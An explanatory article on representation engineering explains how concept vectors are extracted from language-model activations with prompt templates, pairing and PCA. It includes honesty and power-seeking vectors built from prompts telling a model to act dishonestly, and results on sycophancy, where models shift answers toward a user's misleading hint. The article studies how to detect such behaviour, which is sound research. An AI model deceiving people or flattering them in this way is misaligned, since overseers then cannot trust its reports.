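# Representation engineering: concept vectors from prompts and principal component analysis

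## Activations, concept directions and the origin of the method

Representation engineering is a group of methods for studying and controlling a neural network through its activations, the lists of numbers it computes between input and output. In language models, these methods usually work with concept vectors. A concept vector is a direction in the space of these activations that represents a concept such as honesty, risk or happiness. Researchers can use a vector for honesty to measure how strongly the model represents honesty as it processes a new text, or to push the model towards honest answers while it runs.

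Linear Artificial Tomography (LAT) is a procedure for finding such a vector. For each text in a set, a researcher asks the model how much of a named concept the text contains and records the model's activations. The researcher then extracts the direction along which the recordings, or usually the differences between pairs of them, vary most. *Representation Engineering*, published by Zou, Phan and colleagues in October 2023, introduced both the procedure and the name of the field.

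### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. To write a reply, the software picks one of these tokens, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

Each token enters the model as a list of numbers and passes through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network then transforms each token's numbers separately. The layer adds its result to the token's list and passes the sum to the next layer. A token's list at a given layer is called an activation. In GPT-2-XL, a 2019 model used often in this literature, an activation has 1,600 numbers. A forward pass is one run of tokens through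 all the layers. It produces an activation for every token at every layer, so ten tokens in a 48-layer model give 480 activations.

In models that generate text, a token's activation can reflect earlier tokens but not later ones, so only the last token's activation can reflect the whole text. For this reason, when LAT uses a question as a prompt, it normally reads the activation at the end of the question.

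During attention, the model computes two vectors for each token at each layer, a key and a value. It compares a later token with the keys to set how much weight each earlier token gets, then mixes the values in those proportions. Earlier tokens never depend on later ones, so their keys and values stay the same as the text grows, and the software can store them in a key-value cache and reuse them. Adding one token to a text of 1,000 then means computing activations for one token instead of 1,001, although the new token still has to attend to the 1,000 stored entries. The cache only works for the unchanged beginning of a text, so if a word changes, the model has to recompute everything from that word on.

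### Directions and dot products

An activation of 1,600 numbers is a point in a space of 1,600 dimensions, or an arrow from the origin to that point. A direction in this space is an arrow whose length does not matter, so for convenience we give it length 1. The dot product of an activation *h* and a direction *v* measures how far *h* extends along *v*. We compute it by multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results.

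In a two-dimensional example, let the concept vector be *v* = (0.8, 0.6). The activation (11, 2) scores 0.8 × 11 + 0.6 × 2 = 10, and (−11, −2), which points the opposite way, scores −10. The activation (−6, 8) scores 0 because it is at a right angle to *v*, although an activation of the same length pointing along *v* would score 10. Because *v* has length 1, the score of an activation *h* is the length of *h* times the cosine of the angle between *h* and *v*. A detector that uses a concept vector computes this one number for each activation.

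That leaves the question of where *v* comes from. Principal component analysis (PCA) takes a cloud of points and finds the direction along which they spread out most, the first principal component. Suppose a researcher has recorded four activations, whose average happens to be zero:

| Activation | Score along (0.8, 0.6) | Score along (−0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| (11, 2) | 10 | −5 |
| (5, 10) | 10 | 5 |
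| (−11, −2) | −10 | 5 |
| (−5, −10) | −10 | −5 |

The variance, which is the average squared score, is 100 along the first direction and 25 along the second. It is 73 along the horizontal axis and 52 along the vertical axis. No direction has a variance above 100, so (0.8, 0.6) is the first principal component, and it accounts for 80% of the total variance.

If the first two activations came from texts about happy events and the last two from texts about sad ones, the sign of the score would sort them perfectly. But nothing in the calculation specifies mood, so if the texts had differed more in length, it could have returned a direction for length instead. PCA also doesn't determine the sign of the direction, since (−0.8, −0.6) captures the same variance. LAT therefore needs texts or prompts that differ mainly in the concept, and a further step to determine which end of the line means "more".

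### The assumption that concepts are directions

These techniques assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the model's activations, an idea called the linear representation hypothesis. In their survey of the field, *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025) describe the hypothesis as fundamental to the techniques but unproven. They warn that if it fails for some concept, changing one attribute may unintentionally alter others.

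Much of the hypothesis's appeal comes from word embeddings, an older technology that assigns each word one fixed vector. In these embeddings, subtracting "queen" from "king" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "man", as if gender were a fixed step in the space. But this pattern doesn't hold consistently. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) notes that GloVe, a well-known set of embeddings, reached 75% accuracy on an early test of such analogies but fell below 30% on a larger one.

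The strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, that every feature a network uses is a linear direction, looks false. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports that models represent the days of the week and the months of the year in circles, and that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use those circles for calendar arithmetic. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) disputes the circle and finds seven separate points centred on the weekdays. Moving activations along the supposed ring hardly changed the hour the model predicted, whereas pushing them off the ring shifted it by one to two hours. On either account, a single direction would represent "day of the week" poorly.

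The weak form claims only that some features are directions. Evidence for this is plentiful, and the examples Lee and colleagues collect include sentiment, truthfulness, political leaning and geographic position. They object that the claim is hardly a hypothesis, since no single failure could refute it, and that success with one feature in one model does not carry over to the next. The choice of feature can also matter. In a small model trained on the board game Othello, linear classifiers told black discs from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy, but reached 99% when telling the current player's discs from the opponent's. The mathematical results that favour linearity cover only the last layer, while sentiment and many other concepts show up best in the middle layers.

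LAT needs only the weak form to hold for the concept, model and layer being studied. A line is a reasonable first guess for a quality with two ends, such as honest and dishonest, but it remains a guess until someone tests the vector.

### From word pairs to language models

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace the use of PCA on a network's internal states to Jeffrey Elman, who in 1991 used it to follow the hidden states of a small recurrent network as it read a sentence word by word. Researchers only later applied PCA to activations from pairs of prompts to isolate a concept chosen in advance.

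Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, found a direction for gender in 300-dimensional word embeddings trained on Google News. The difference between a single pair of words is unreliable because words have other uses. For example, "man" is also an exclamation and a verb, and "grandfather" is a verb applied to regulations while "grandmother" is not. So they took ten pairs, including she/he, woman/man and mother/father, and ran PCA on the ten differences. A single component explained most of the variance. When they ran PCA on ten random vectors, the variance explained fell gradually from one component to the next, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the gender result. They then scored occupation words along the gender direction and subtracted the gender component from words that ought to be neutral. These embeddings gave each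 word one fixed vector, whereas a language model's activations change with the context.

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) moved the search to language models in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They tried to determine whether a statement is true from the model's activations alone, without using labels or trusting the model's answer. They wrote each yes–no question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and recorded an activation for each version. They then subtracted the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation, and did the same for "No", to remove the difference in wording. Ideally, the only remaining difference within each pair is that one version is true and the other false.

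Their main method, Contrast-Consistent Search, trains a small classifier on these activations. Writing *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ for the probabilities it gives to the two versions being true, training minimises

[*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second rules out the solution of assigning 0.5 to everything. The method reached 71.2% accuracy across ten datasets, averaged over five models, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after correcting for bias towards one option. A classifier trained with labels reached 83.7%.

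A side experiment in the same paper matters more to the origin of LAT. Burns and colleagues dropped the training and took the top principal component of the differences within pairs. This gave 70.1% accuracy, so most of the benefit came from the pairing and very little from the special objective. Neither method identifies which side of the line is "true", so the team scored each by whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy. They did not test a model that actively lies, and they note that the approach requires the model to be evaluating whether a statement is true. Bartoszcze and colleagues report that later work found persistent problems with generalisation.

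While Burns and colleagues only read activations, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) changed them in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. Their method, activation addition, needs only two prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". It runs both through the model, subtracts one set of activations from the other at a chosen layer, multiplies the difference by a strength setting, and adds the result to the activations while the model processes an unrelated prompt. A vector for weddings made GPT-2-XL mention weddings in more than 90% of its continuations at the best layer, compared with about 2% without it. The effects were smaller for subtler goals. On a test of toxic continuations, OPT's toxicity score fell from 0.134 to 0.112, but its text became noticeably less fluent. The score for the newer LLaMA-3 fell from 0.114 to 0.108.

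By October 2023, most of the method's components already existed. Zou and colleagues combined reading and control in one programme, tested it on many concepts, from morality and power-seeking to emotion and memorised text, and replaced the earlier word pairs and yes–no answers with prompts that name the concept. The field grew quickly. Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 130 papers in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, and counted over 100 that had appeared within a year. Some of the papers they reviewed use curved or otherwise non-linear representations instead of linear ones.

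### Why start from representations

Zou and colleagues also argued for changing to an approach they call "top-down". Mechanistic interpretability, the main rival programme, tries to reverse-engineer a network from its parts by identifying neurons and the circuits they form. Zou and colleagues liken this to explaining thought by the connections between individual neurons, and they prefer another view from neuroscience, which starts from patterns of activity across whole populations. Finding circuits takes a great deal of manual work, and complex systems have properties that are hard to see in any of their parts. One could in principle derive psychology from neurotransmitters, or understand a program from its machine-level instructions, but these are seldom useful starting points. Zou and colleagues therefore propose picking a high-level concept that matters for safety, finding its representation,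 and breaking it down further if needed. They want circuit research to continue alongside this work, with the two levels eventually connected.

This is a persuasive argument about where to begin, but Zou and colleagues also doubt that circuits could fully explain a network even in principle, partly because some networks keep working after researchers remove entire layers. That could equally mean that several circuits do the same job. Starting at the top also doesn't guarantee that a direction labeled "honesty" has much to do with honesty. Zou and colleagues accept that reading the activations establishes only a correlation, and that a causal claim requires changing them and observing the result. The two approaches have since become less distinct, and Barez and colleagues cover representation engineering as one topic within mechanistic interpretability.

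LAT requires access to a model's activations. Companies that offer a model through a chat window or a programming interface normally return only text, so the method is available mainly to a model's developer and to anyone who runs a model with open weights, meaning one whose trained parameters can be downloaded. Burns, Turner and Zou and their colleagues all used open-weight models, the largest with about 70 billion parameters.

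## The prompt: asking about a concept and choosing where to read

Zou and colleagues modelled LAT on brain imaging, in which researchers give a person a task and record their brain activity while they do it. In LAT, the task is a prompt. The researcher words the prompt, chooses the texts that go into it and picks the token at which to record the activation. PCA returns the direction of greatest variation, so what the vector represents depends heavily on these choices.

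### Prompts that ask for a judgement

To find a vector for a concept, Zou and colleagues insert a text, which they call a stimulus, into a fixed template. The template for concepts reads "Consider the amount of [concept] in the following: [stimulus]. The amount of [concept] is". The prompt stops where an answer would begin. The model doesn't have to write the answer, since LAT needs only the activations.

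The wording varies from task to task:

| Target | Before the stimulus | Stimulus | After the stimulus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | "Consider the amount of truthfulness in the following answer:" | A question and a possible answer | "The amount of truthfulness in the answer is" |
| Utility | "Consider the happiness in the following scenario:" | A short scenario | "The happiness of the scenario is" |
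| Morality | "Consider the acceptability of the action in the following scenario:" | A description of an action | Nothing |

The prompt sometimes uses a different word from the name of the target concept. It uses "happiness" for utility, a philosopher's term for how good an outcome is, and "acceptability" for morality. A vector from the utility prompt is therefore strictly a vector for happiness, which differs from utility because a happy scenario is not always a good one.

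The utility prompt is formatted as a chat. It puts the question in the user's turn and supplies "The happiness of the scenario is" as the start of the model's reply. The morality prompt ends where the reply would start.

### Prompts that set a behaviour

A model might recognise a lie in someone else's words without lying itself. Zou and colleagues use the term "functions" for processes such as lying or seeking power. They study these with a function template, a pair of prompts that tell the model to behave in opposite ways. For honesty, one prompt is "Pretend you're an honest person making statements about the world", and the other replaces "an honest" with "a dishonest".

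The same statement then follows each prompt as the model's reply. For honesty, Zou and colleagues took true statements from a dataset by Azaria and Mitchell. The model processes the supplied reply once after each instruction, without generating any text itself, and the researcher records the activation at every token. A reply of seven tokens gives seven pairs of activations. Zou and colleagues read every token because honest or dishonest behavior has to continue throughout a reply, whereas a question about a text calls for an answer at one position.

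Because the replies match word for word, any difference within a pair comes from the instructions. But the two instructions can differ in more than the intended behaviour. The prompts for power-seeking contrast "an ambitious, power-seeking" person with "a docile, power-aversive" one, so the resulting vector may partly reflect ambition and docility. A vector for honesty could also reflect being told to be dishonest, which is different from being dishonest. The honesty detector, which scores a model's replies token by token, uses a vector of this kind.

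A concept template makes the model judge a text, while a function template makes it behave in a certain way. Zou and colleagues compare this to the difference between declarative knowledge (knowing that something is the case) and procedural knowledge (knowing how to do something). They extracted both kinds of vector for morality and power. In their experience, the concept vectors were useful for tracking the model's judgements about a situation, but the function vectors were better for tracking whether the model itself was inclined to act immorally or seek power.

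### Choosing the stimuli

LAT needs few stimuli, and Zou and colleagues typically used between 5 and 128 pairs. The texts should vary in how much of the concept they contain, but nobody has to label them. For concepts, the stimuli were mostly short scenarios, such as everyday events that differ in how pleasant they are. For functions, the default was a general set of instructions and replies with no particular connection to the behaviour.

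A model can also write the stimuli. Zou and colleagues compared three sources of stimuli for truthfulness. The first was 50 examples from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. The second was five question-and-answer pairs that LLaMA-2-Chat-13B, an open-weight chat model from Meta, wrote when asked for answers of varying truthfulness. The third was the six sample questions that come with TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and the same model wrote a false answer to each. The source made little difference when the team tested the resulting vectors on TruthfulQA. Averaged over three sizes of LLaMA-2-Chat, the accuracies were within four percentage points of one another.

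Zou and colleagues avoid labels partly because labels carry the biases of the people who supply them. They also hope to find concepts that a model understands better than any human annotator. But their procedure still relies on some human judgement. Asking a model for answers of varying truthfulness builds the contrast into the data, and the team used a few labelled examples to choose the layer and the sign of the vector. For the concept of power, their vectors generalised better when they used human rankings to pair scenarios with very different amounts of power.

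Using a small set can also lower accuracy. Zou and colleagues report that a small fraction of their runs on question-answering tests scored far below the average, which they attribute to samples whose texts happened to differ in some superficial feature that PCA picked up.

### Which token to read

By default, LAT reads the activation at the last token of a concept template. The model uses this activation to predict the first word of the answer, so the activation should contain a judgement about the concept.

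The alternative is to read the token that names the concept. If the word is split into several tokens, as "truthfulness" is into "truth", "ful" and "ness", one can pick the most representative token or average them. In a model that generates text, the name must come after the stimulus, because an activation can't reflect later tokens. In "Consider the happiness in the following scenario", the model processes "happiness" before the scenario, so only the second "happiness", in the closing phrase, is useful. The morality prompt has no closing phrase, so it has no such token.

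In encoder models, an older type that analyses text without generating it, each token's representation can reflect the text both before and after it. Zou and colleagues therefore drop the closing phrase for these models and read the representation at the concept's name in the opening question.

The best token to read from also depends on the layer. On the utility task, Zou and colleagues got high accuracy from the word "happiness" in the middle layers, and from the last token in the middle and later layers. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) gives a reason to expect a pattern like this. In early layers, information about a concept is mainly at the tokens that describe it, because the model has not yet moved it to other tokens.

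The choice matters more when something in the prompt could mislead the model. Language models tend to agree with a user's stated opinions, which researchers call sycophancy. To test its effect on LAT, Zou and colleagues added a remark in which the user guesses at random that the answer is low or high, then says they are curious what the model thinks. They extracted the vectors from ordinary prompts and used the misleading ones only for testing. For comparison, they asked the model directly for a rating on a seven-step scale from "very low" to "very high".

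The table shows accuracy in per cent on Utility, a task from the ETHICS dataset made up of pairs of scenarios, one more pleasant than the other. Each cell lists the accuracy without the hint first, then with it.

| LLaMA-2-Chat model | Direct rating | Last token | "Happiness" token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 80.3 → 57.7 | 79.2 → 67.8 | 76.5 → 74.6 |
| 13B | 78.7 → 66.6 | 80.4 → 71.7 | 78.6 → 76.9 |
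| 70B | 83.9 → 73.3 | 79.4 → 73.5 | 79.6 → 79.1 |

With the smallest model, the hint lowered accuracy by 11.4 points at the last token but only 1.9 at "happiness". This may be because the last token comes right before the answer, so its activation reflects whatever the model is about to output, including agreement with the user. Without a hint, reading at "happiness" was slightly less accurate than reading at the last token in the two smaller models.

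Zou and colleagues conclude that hints affect LAT less than they affect the model's direct ratings. Their Utility results support this, but their results on other tests are mixed. On TruthfulQA, the hint lowered LAT's accuracy at the 7B model's last token from 53.9% to 37.9%, while the accuracy of the model's direct ratings fell only from 32.2% to 27.3%. At "ful", the middle of "truthfulness", LAT's accuracy on the same model barely changed, from 52.4% to 51.8%. But reading at the concept's name isn't always safer. With the 70B model, accuracy fell more at "ness" (from 61.8% to 49.9%) than at the last token (from 64.3% to 58.1%). Anyone who expects misleading text would have to test several positions on their model.

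### What the question adds

Zou and colleagues also tested whether LAT needs the question. When they ran the Utility scenarios through LLaMA-2-Chat-13B without the template, accuracy dropped sharply. They take this as proof that the template is important to the method.

However, the test covers only one concept, and removing the template changes several things at once. The model no longer sees the word "happiness" or a request to judge the scenario, and the last token is now the end of the scenario instead of a word that calls for an answer. Asking an irrelevant question would help separate these effects. If asking about a scenario's topic worked as well as asking about its happiness, the benefit would be very unlikely to come from naming the concept.

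Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy (2025), in *Do Prompts Reshape Representations?*, made a similar comparison with BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, much smaller and older models. They wrapped texts in 20 prompts about toxicity, sentiment, topic or logical entailment, and in five strings of random words such as "Spiky hospital aspiring tooth scale?". They then trained classifiers on the resulting activations. Relevant prompts did not consistently beat irrelevant ones. On toxic comments and film reviews, BERT generally did better with any prompt, even a random one, than with none, whereas GPT-2 did worse. They also measured how well the activations grouped by class. For film reviews, one version of BERT scored 88.42 without a prompt, 88.56 with questions about sentiment and 88.55 with questions about topic.

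These results may be compatible with those of Zou and colleagues. Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy mostly averaged the activations of all tokens, while LAT reads only the token where the answer is due. They also used labels to train their classifiers. A classifier trained this way can detect faint information, whereas PCA finds only the directions of greatest variation. A question could therefore help PCA by making the concept more prominent, even if it added no new information for a trained classifier.

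PCA can also pick out a prominent feature instead of the intended concept. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, tested the PCA method of Burns and colleagues on film reviews, with the labels "positive" and "negative" in place of "Yes" and "No". With ordinary prompts, it separated good reviews from bad ones. They then added either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random for each review, to the end of both versions. The subtraction did not remove the effect of this shared word. PCA on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, sorted the reviews by the added word, and its accuracy on their sentiment fell to 50%, which is chance.

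A more realistic change had a similar effect. Farquhar and colleagues introduced a character, Alice, described her as an expert whom everyone copies, and added her randomly chosen opinion of each review to the prompt. PCA then recovered Alice's opinion instead of the sentiment. In a model trained to follow instructions, they had to repeat her opinion several times to get an equally clear result. Unimportant details of the wording could also change the outcome, and they see no principled reason to prefer one prompt over another.

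Naming a concept in the prompt may well make it more prominent, but this can't guarantee that the concept outweighs every other difference between the stimuli. Farquhar and colleagues put Alice's opinion into the prompts used for extraction and got a vector for the wrong thing, though their prompts did not use LAT's template. Zou and colleagues tested misleading hints, but they added the hints only after extracting the vector, so their test doesn't settle whether naming the concept prevents this error.

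### Vectors from "Tell me about"

A simpler prompt has become common in research on whether models can report their own internal states. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, needed vectors for many everyday words, so that he could insert them into the activations of Anthropic's Claude models and ask whether the models noticed. For the word "dust", he gave the model the prompt "Tell me about dust." and recorded the activation at the last token before the reply. He did the same for 100 baseline words, including "desks", "honey" and "justice", and subtracted their average:

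*v*(dust) = *h*(dust) − average of *h* over the baseline words

Here *h* is the recorded activation. Subtracting the average is necessary because every prompt of this form produces much the same activation, whatever the word. The subtraction removes the shared part and leaves what is specific to "dust". This method uses no stimuli or PCA.

A prompt like "Tell me about honesty" gives a different kind of vector from LAT's. The model is about to discuss a subject, not judge a text or behave in a certain way, so the vector should represent honesty as a topic. It probably wouldn't work as a lie detector, because a dishonest answer about taxes need not involve that topic. The two ends of a LAT vector for honesty stand for honest and dishonest, but Lindsey notes that the reverse of a vector like *v*(dust) has no obvious meaning. He also cautions that his vectors may carry meanings other than the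 intended one.

Other researchers have adapted this method. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) applies Lindsey's recipe to 500 concepts in Gemma3-27B, an open-weight model from Google. The cosine similarity between pairs of vectors averaged 0.03, so most of the vectors did not share one dominant direction, but the standard deviation was 0.28, so many pairs still overlapped noticeably. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* drops "Tell me about" and reads the activation at the word itself, partly to keep quirks of the prompt out of the vector. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) also reads at the word, in the prompt "Here is a word:", and subtracts the average activation over 99 other words.

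*Latent Introspection* (2026) uses a method closer to LAT. It contrasts prompts such as "Please talk about cats" and "Please talk about anything", adds various openings for the reply, and applies PCA to the resulting pairs. Adding the "cat" vector to the activations made the model bring up cats unprompted, which suggests that the vector represents the intended topic.

### Does the question create what it measures?

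A LAT concept prompt names the concept both during extraction and when a researcher later scores a new text, so the model may compute something it would not have computed otherwise. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) train linear probes on ordinary text with no question added. They list a lower risk of "cueing the model toward the target concept" as one advantage, but do not measure how much cueing affects LAT.

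Suppose a model is summarising a story in which a man congratulates his brother on a promotion. It might write the summary without representing envy. If a researcher then asks how much envy the story contains, attention brings information about the two brothers to the end of the question, where the model evaluates it. A high score would show that the model finds envy in the story when asked, but not that envy played any part in the summary.

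Evidence suggests that merely mentioning a concept affects activations. Lindsey told Claude models to think about some word, such as "aquariums", while they copied out an unrelated sentence. The activations on the copied sentence moved towards the vector for that word. In most of the models, the activations were closer to that vector than to vectors for unrelated words even when Lindsey told the model *not* to think about the word.

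For LAT, though, this simple kind of cueing may do little harm. The concept's name appears in every prompt, so if it shifts all the activations equally, subtracting one from another removes the shift. Such a shift also doesn't change which of two texts scores higher. But subtraction doesn't remove the judgement that the question elicits, because that judgement depends on the text.

Zou and colleagues would reply that the template is meant to provoke a judgement. They designed it to "stimulate the model's understanding" of a concept, and they found that presenting a striking text on its own doesn't guarantee a clear response. This is a good answer when someone wants the model's assessment of a text, such as which of two plans is riskier, because it doesn't matter then whether the model would have thought about risk without being asked.

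The reply is much weaker when the aim is to find out what a model was doing as it wrote. A model asked about its own output might recognise a deception that it had not represented while writing, or miss one that it had. Vectors from function templates avoid part of this problem, because researchers need the instruction to be honest or dishonest only to extract the vector and can then apply the vector to ordinary output.

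A model doesn't always need a question to represent an abstract concept, either. Abdelwahab and colleagues built sets of matched sentences for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. In one sentence about ambition, the speaker aims to reach a million followers, while in its counterpart the speaker only needs the followers to see something. In Llama-3-8B, probes trained on these sentences did far better than chance at every layer after the initial embedding, although no prompt had named the concept. The probes needed thousands of labelled examples, however, and later experiments directly compare trained probes with and without a question.

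## From recorded activations to one vector

A concept template gives one activation per stimulus, and a function template gives one for each token of a reply. Zou and colleagues turn these activations into a single direction by pairing them, subtracting one member of each pair from the other and running PCA on the differences. This finds the intended concept only if the concept makes the differences vary more than anything else does. Subtracting in the wrong order can remove the concept altogether.

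### The algorithm

At each layer of the model, the researcher:

1. divides the stimuli into pairs, usually at random;
2. subtracts one activation in each pair from the other, which leaves one difference per pair;
3. normalises the differences;
4. runs PCA on them and keeps the first principal component;
5. uses labels to determine which end of this line means "more" of the concept, and reverses the vector if necessary.

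The result is that layer's reading vector. A model with 32 layers yields 32 reading vectors, and the researcher keeps the one that performs best on a few labelled examples. To score a new text, the researcher puts it in the same template, records the activation at the same token, normalises it with values saved from the extraction, and takes its dot product with the vector.

Zou and colleagues write the third step as "normalize", without a formula. They could mean scaling each difference to length 1, so that every pair counts equally. They could also mean subtracting the average, since scaling produces no values to save for later. Floyed, in *Source code for panda_guard.role.defenses.repe_utils.rep_readers*, adapted their public code for the PandaGuard software project. This version subtracts the average and does not scale anything to length 1.

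### Where labels enter

Zou and colleagues call the method unsupervised because the PCA uses no labels, but choosing the sign and layer requires some. For TruthfulQA, they made both choices using 25 labelled science questions when the stimuli came from the same source, and five extra model-written examples when the model had written the stimuli. For probability, risk and monetary value, they extracted each vector from 50 pairs and chose the layer with another 25.

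The sign is a yes-or-no choice, so setting it takes very little data. Floyed's code counts how often the example labelled as having more of the concept gets the highest score in its group, and how often it gets the lowest. It reverses the vector if the lowest score is more common. If a correctly oriented vector ranks 80% of pairs correctly, a majority vote over five labelled pairs gives the right sign 94% of the time, and with 25 pairs an error is very unlikely. If the vector is unrelated to the concept, the vote is equally likely to pick either sign, however many pairs are labelled.

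The choice of layer has more influence on the results. Zou and colleagues compared TruthfulQA accuracy at the layer they had chosen beforehand with accuracy at the layer that scored best on the test itself. The gap ranged from 0.2 to 10 percentage points across three model sizes and three sets of stimuli. It was largest for LLaMA-2-Chat-13B with the six sample questions, where accuracy was 54.2% at the chosen layer and 64.2% at the best one. Nobody could obtain the higher figure in practice, because identifying the best layer this way requires the answers to the test.

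With function templates, the researcher has labels even though nobody has annotated the stimuli, because they know which activation came from the instruction to be honest and which from the instruction to be dishonest.

### When the first component is the concept

We can work out when PCA succeeds if we leave out normalisation. Suppose half of the stimuli contain the concept and half do not. Let the difference of means, *m*, be the average activation with the concept minus the average without it. Within each group, activations vary around the group's average because the texts differ in length, topic, tone and so on. Assume this variation has the same covariance matrix *S* in both groups. Its variance along a unit vector *v* is then *v*ᵀ*Sv*.

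Now pick two stimuli at random and subtract one activation from the other. The scatter of the two texts adds up, which contributes 2*v*ᵀ*Sv* to the variance along *v*. In half of all pairs, both texts come from the same group and the concept cancels out. In the other half, the concept contributes either +*m* or −*m*, and its squared score along *v* is (*m* · *v*)². On average, the squared score of a difference is

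½(*m* · *v*)² + 2*v*ᵀ*Sv*

In matrix form, this is ½*mm*ᵀ + 2*S*. Since +*m* and −*m* are equally common, the differences average to zero, so the expression is their variance along *v*. PCA returns the direction that maximises this variance. That direction is close to *m* only if the concept's term outweighs the variance from other differences between the texts.

For example, let *m* = (2, 0), so the concept lies along the horizontal axis. Let the scatter have variance 0.25 along this axis and *u* along the vertical one, with no correlation between them. The score is ½ × 4 + 2 × 0.25 = 2.5 for the horizontal axis and 2*u* for the vertical axis. If *u* is 1, the vertical score is 2 and PCA returns the concept direction. If *u* is 1.5, the vertical score is 3 and PCA returns a vertical vector, along which texts with and without the concept have the same average. The difference of means is (2,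 0) in both cases.

PCA can fail like this even when the model represents the concept clearly. Along the horizontal axis, the two averages are 2 apart and the standard deviation is 0.5. If the scatter is Gaussian, a threshold halfway between the averages sorts 98% of the texts correctly, whatever the value of *u*. PCA can't use this separation because it has no information about which texts contain the concept.

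The result is often a blend of the concept and something else. If the variances stay at 0.25 and 1 but the scatter along the two axes is correlated, with a covariance of 0.3, the first component is about (0.83, 0.55), which is 34 degrees away from the concept. A detector using this vector would sort 83% of the texts correctly instead of 98%.

PCA on the activations themselves, without any pairs, would use the matrix ¼*mm*ᵀ + *S*. This is half of the matrix above, so it has the same first component, and random pairing has no benefit if there are plenty of stimuli. Pairing does help when every pair contains one text with the concept and one without, in random order, because the concept's term then doubles. The horizontal axis then scores 4.5 and is the first component even when *u* is 1.5. This may be why pairing by human rankings helped Zou and colleagues with the concept of power. Pairing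 texts that are otherwise alike also helps, by reducing the scatter.

Scaling each difference to length 1 would make random pairs work slightly worse in this example. A difference between two texts from the same group contains only scatter and tends to be short, so scaling gives it more weight. With *u* at 1 and Gaussian scatter, the concept axis's share of the total falls from 56% to about 53%. But scaling also stops one unusual text from dominating the result.

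### Why the order of the pairs alternates

With a function template, each pair consists of activations recorded at the same token after two opposite instructions. Each difference is *m* plus noise, where *m* is now the average effect of telling the model to be honest instead of dishonest. Much of the scatter cancels because the replies match word for word. Suppose the remaining noise has a variance of 0.5 along the concept axis and 0.8 along the other axis.

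PCA normally starts by subtracting the average of its inputs, a step known as centring. If every pair's difference is taken as "honest minus dishonest", the average is *m*, so centring removes what the researcher wants to find. Only the noise remains, and PCA returns the wrong axis by 0.8 to 0.5.

Zou and colleagues avoid this by reversing every other difference:

(−1)*ⁱ* (*h*⁺*ᵢ* − *h*⁻*ᵢ*)

Here *h*⁺*ᵢ* and *h*⁻*ᵢ* are the two activations in pair *i*. Half of the differences now lie near *m* and half near −*m*, so they average roughly zero and centring removes almost nothing. The concept axis then scores 4 + 0.5 = 4.5 against 0.8. Concept templates don't need this step, because random pairs already come in either order.

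The table lists the variance along each axis for every case so far, with *m* = (2, 0) throughout.

| Pairs | Concept axis | Other axis | PCA returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, *u* = 1 | 2.5 | 2 | Concept |
| Random, *u* = 1.5 | 2.5 | 3 | Other axis |
| One text of each kind, random order, *u* = 1.5 | 4.5 | 3 | Concept |
| Same reply, alternating order | 4.5 | 0.8 | Concept |
| Same reply, fixed order | 0.5 | 0.8 | Other axis |

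Floyed's version of the authors' code centres its inputs by subtracting their average, then passes them to the PCA routine of scikit-learn, a standard Python library. That routine centres them again, which changes nothing. If the inputs are differences taken in a fixed order, centring removes the part they share. The code also subtracts the saved average from each new activation before scoring it. A comment in the file describes the effect of a similar step as "moot" because scoring is comparative. That is correct for ranking two texts, since both scores shift equally, but anyone using a fixed threshold for detection would have to account for the shift.

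*EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering, includes a variant that doesn't depend on the order. It subtracts each pair's midpoint from both activations and runs PCA on the results. These are half the difference and its opposite, so their average is zero and centring doesn't remove *m*. The framework also offers PCA on plain differences, which preserves *m* only if the order varies or the routine skips centring.

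In *Two bugs in repeng*, bamdad reports running into the centring problem with *repeng*, a Python library for making such vectors. To make a vector for oceans, bamdad paired the prompt "Tell me about oceans." with prompts about a list of baseline words. The activation for oceans was the same in every pair, so centring left only the variation among the baseline words. The resulting vector matched the first principal component of the baseline activations alone, with a cosine of 1.000 at every layer. Vectors from two halves of the data had a similarity of only about 0.1 to 0.4, compared with about 0.98 for the difference of means. Lindsey's recipe for the word "dust" avoids the problem because it uses the average difference instead of PCA.

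Bugs like this can go unnoticed because PCA on plain differences sometimes still finds the concept. Centring removes only the concept's average strength, so any variation in strength between pairs remains. Suppose the instruction shifts activations by 0.5*m* in half of the pairs and by 1.5*m* in the rest. The concept axis then has a variance of 1.5, with 1 from the concept and 0.5 from noise. This exceeds 0.8, so PCA picks the concept axis, but only because the concept's strength happened to vary.

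Centring can also remove an unwanted difference. Burns and colleagues used it to remove the difference between "Yes" and "No", which every pair shares. The difference in truth remains because its sign changes with the correct answer. With honest and dishonest instructions, however, the shared difference is the concept itself, so centring removes what the researcher is looking for. A researcher therefore has to know whether they want the shared difference before running PCA.

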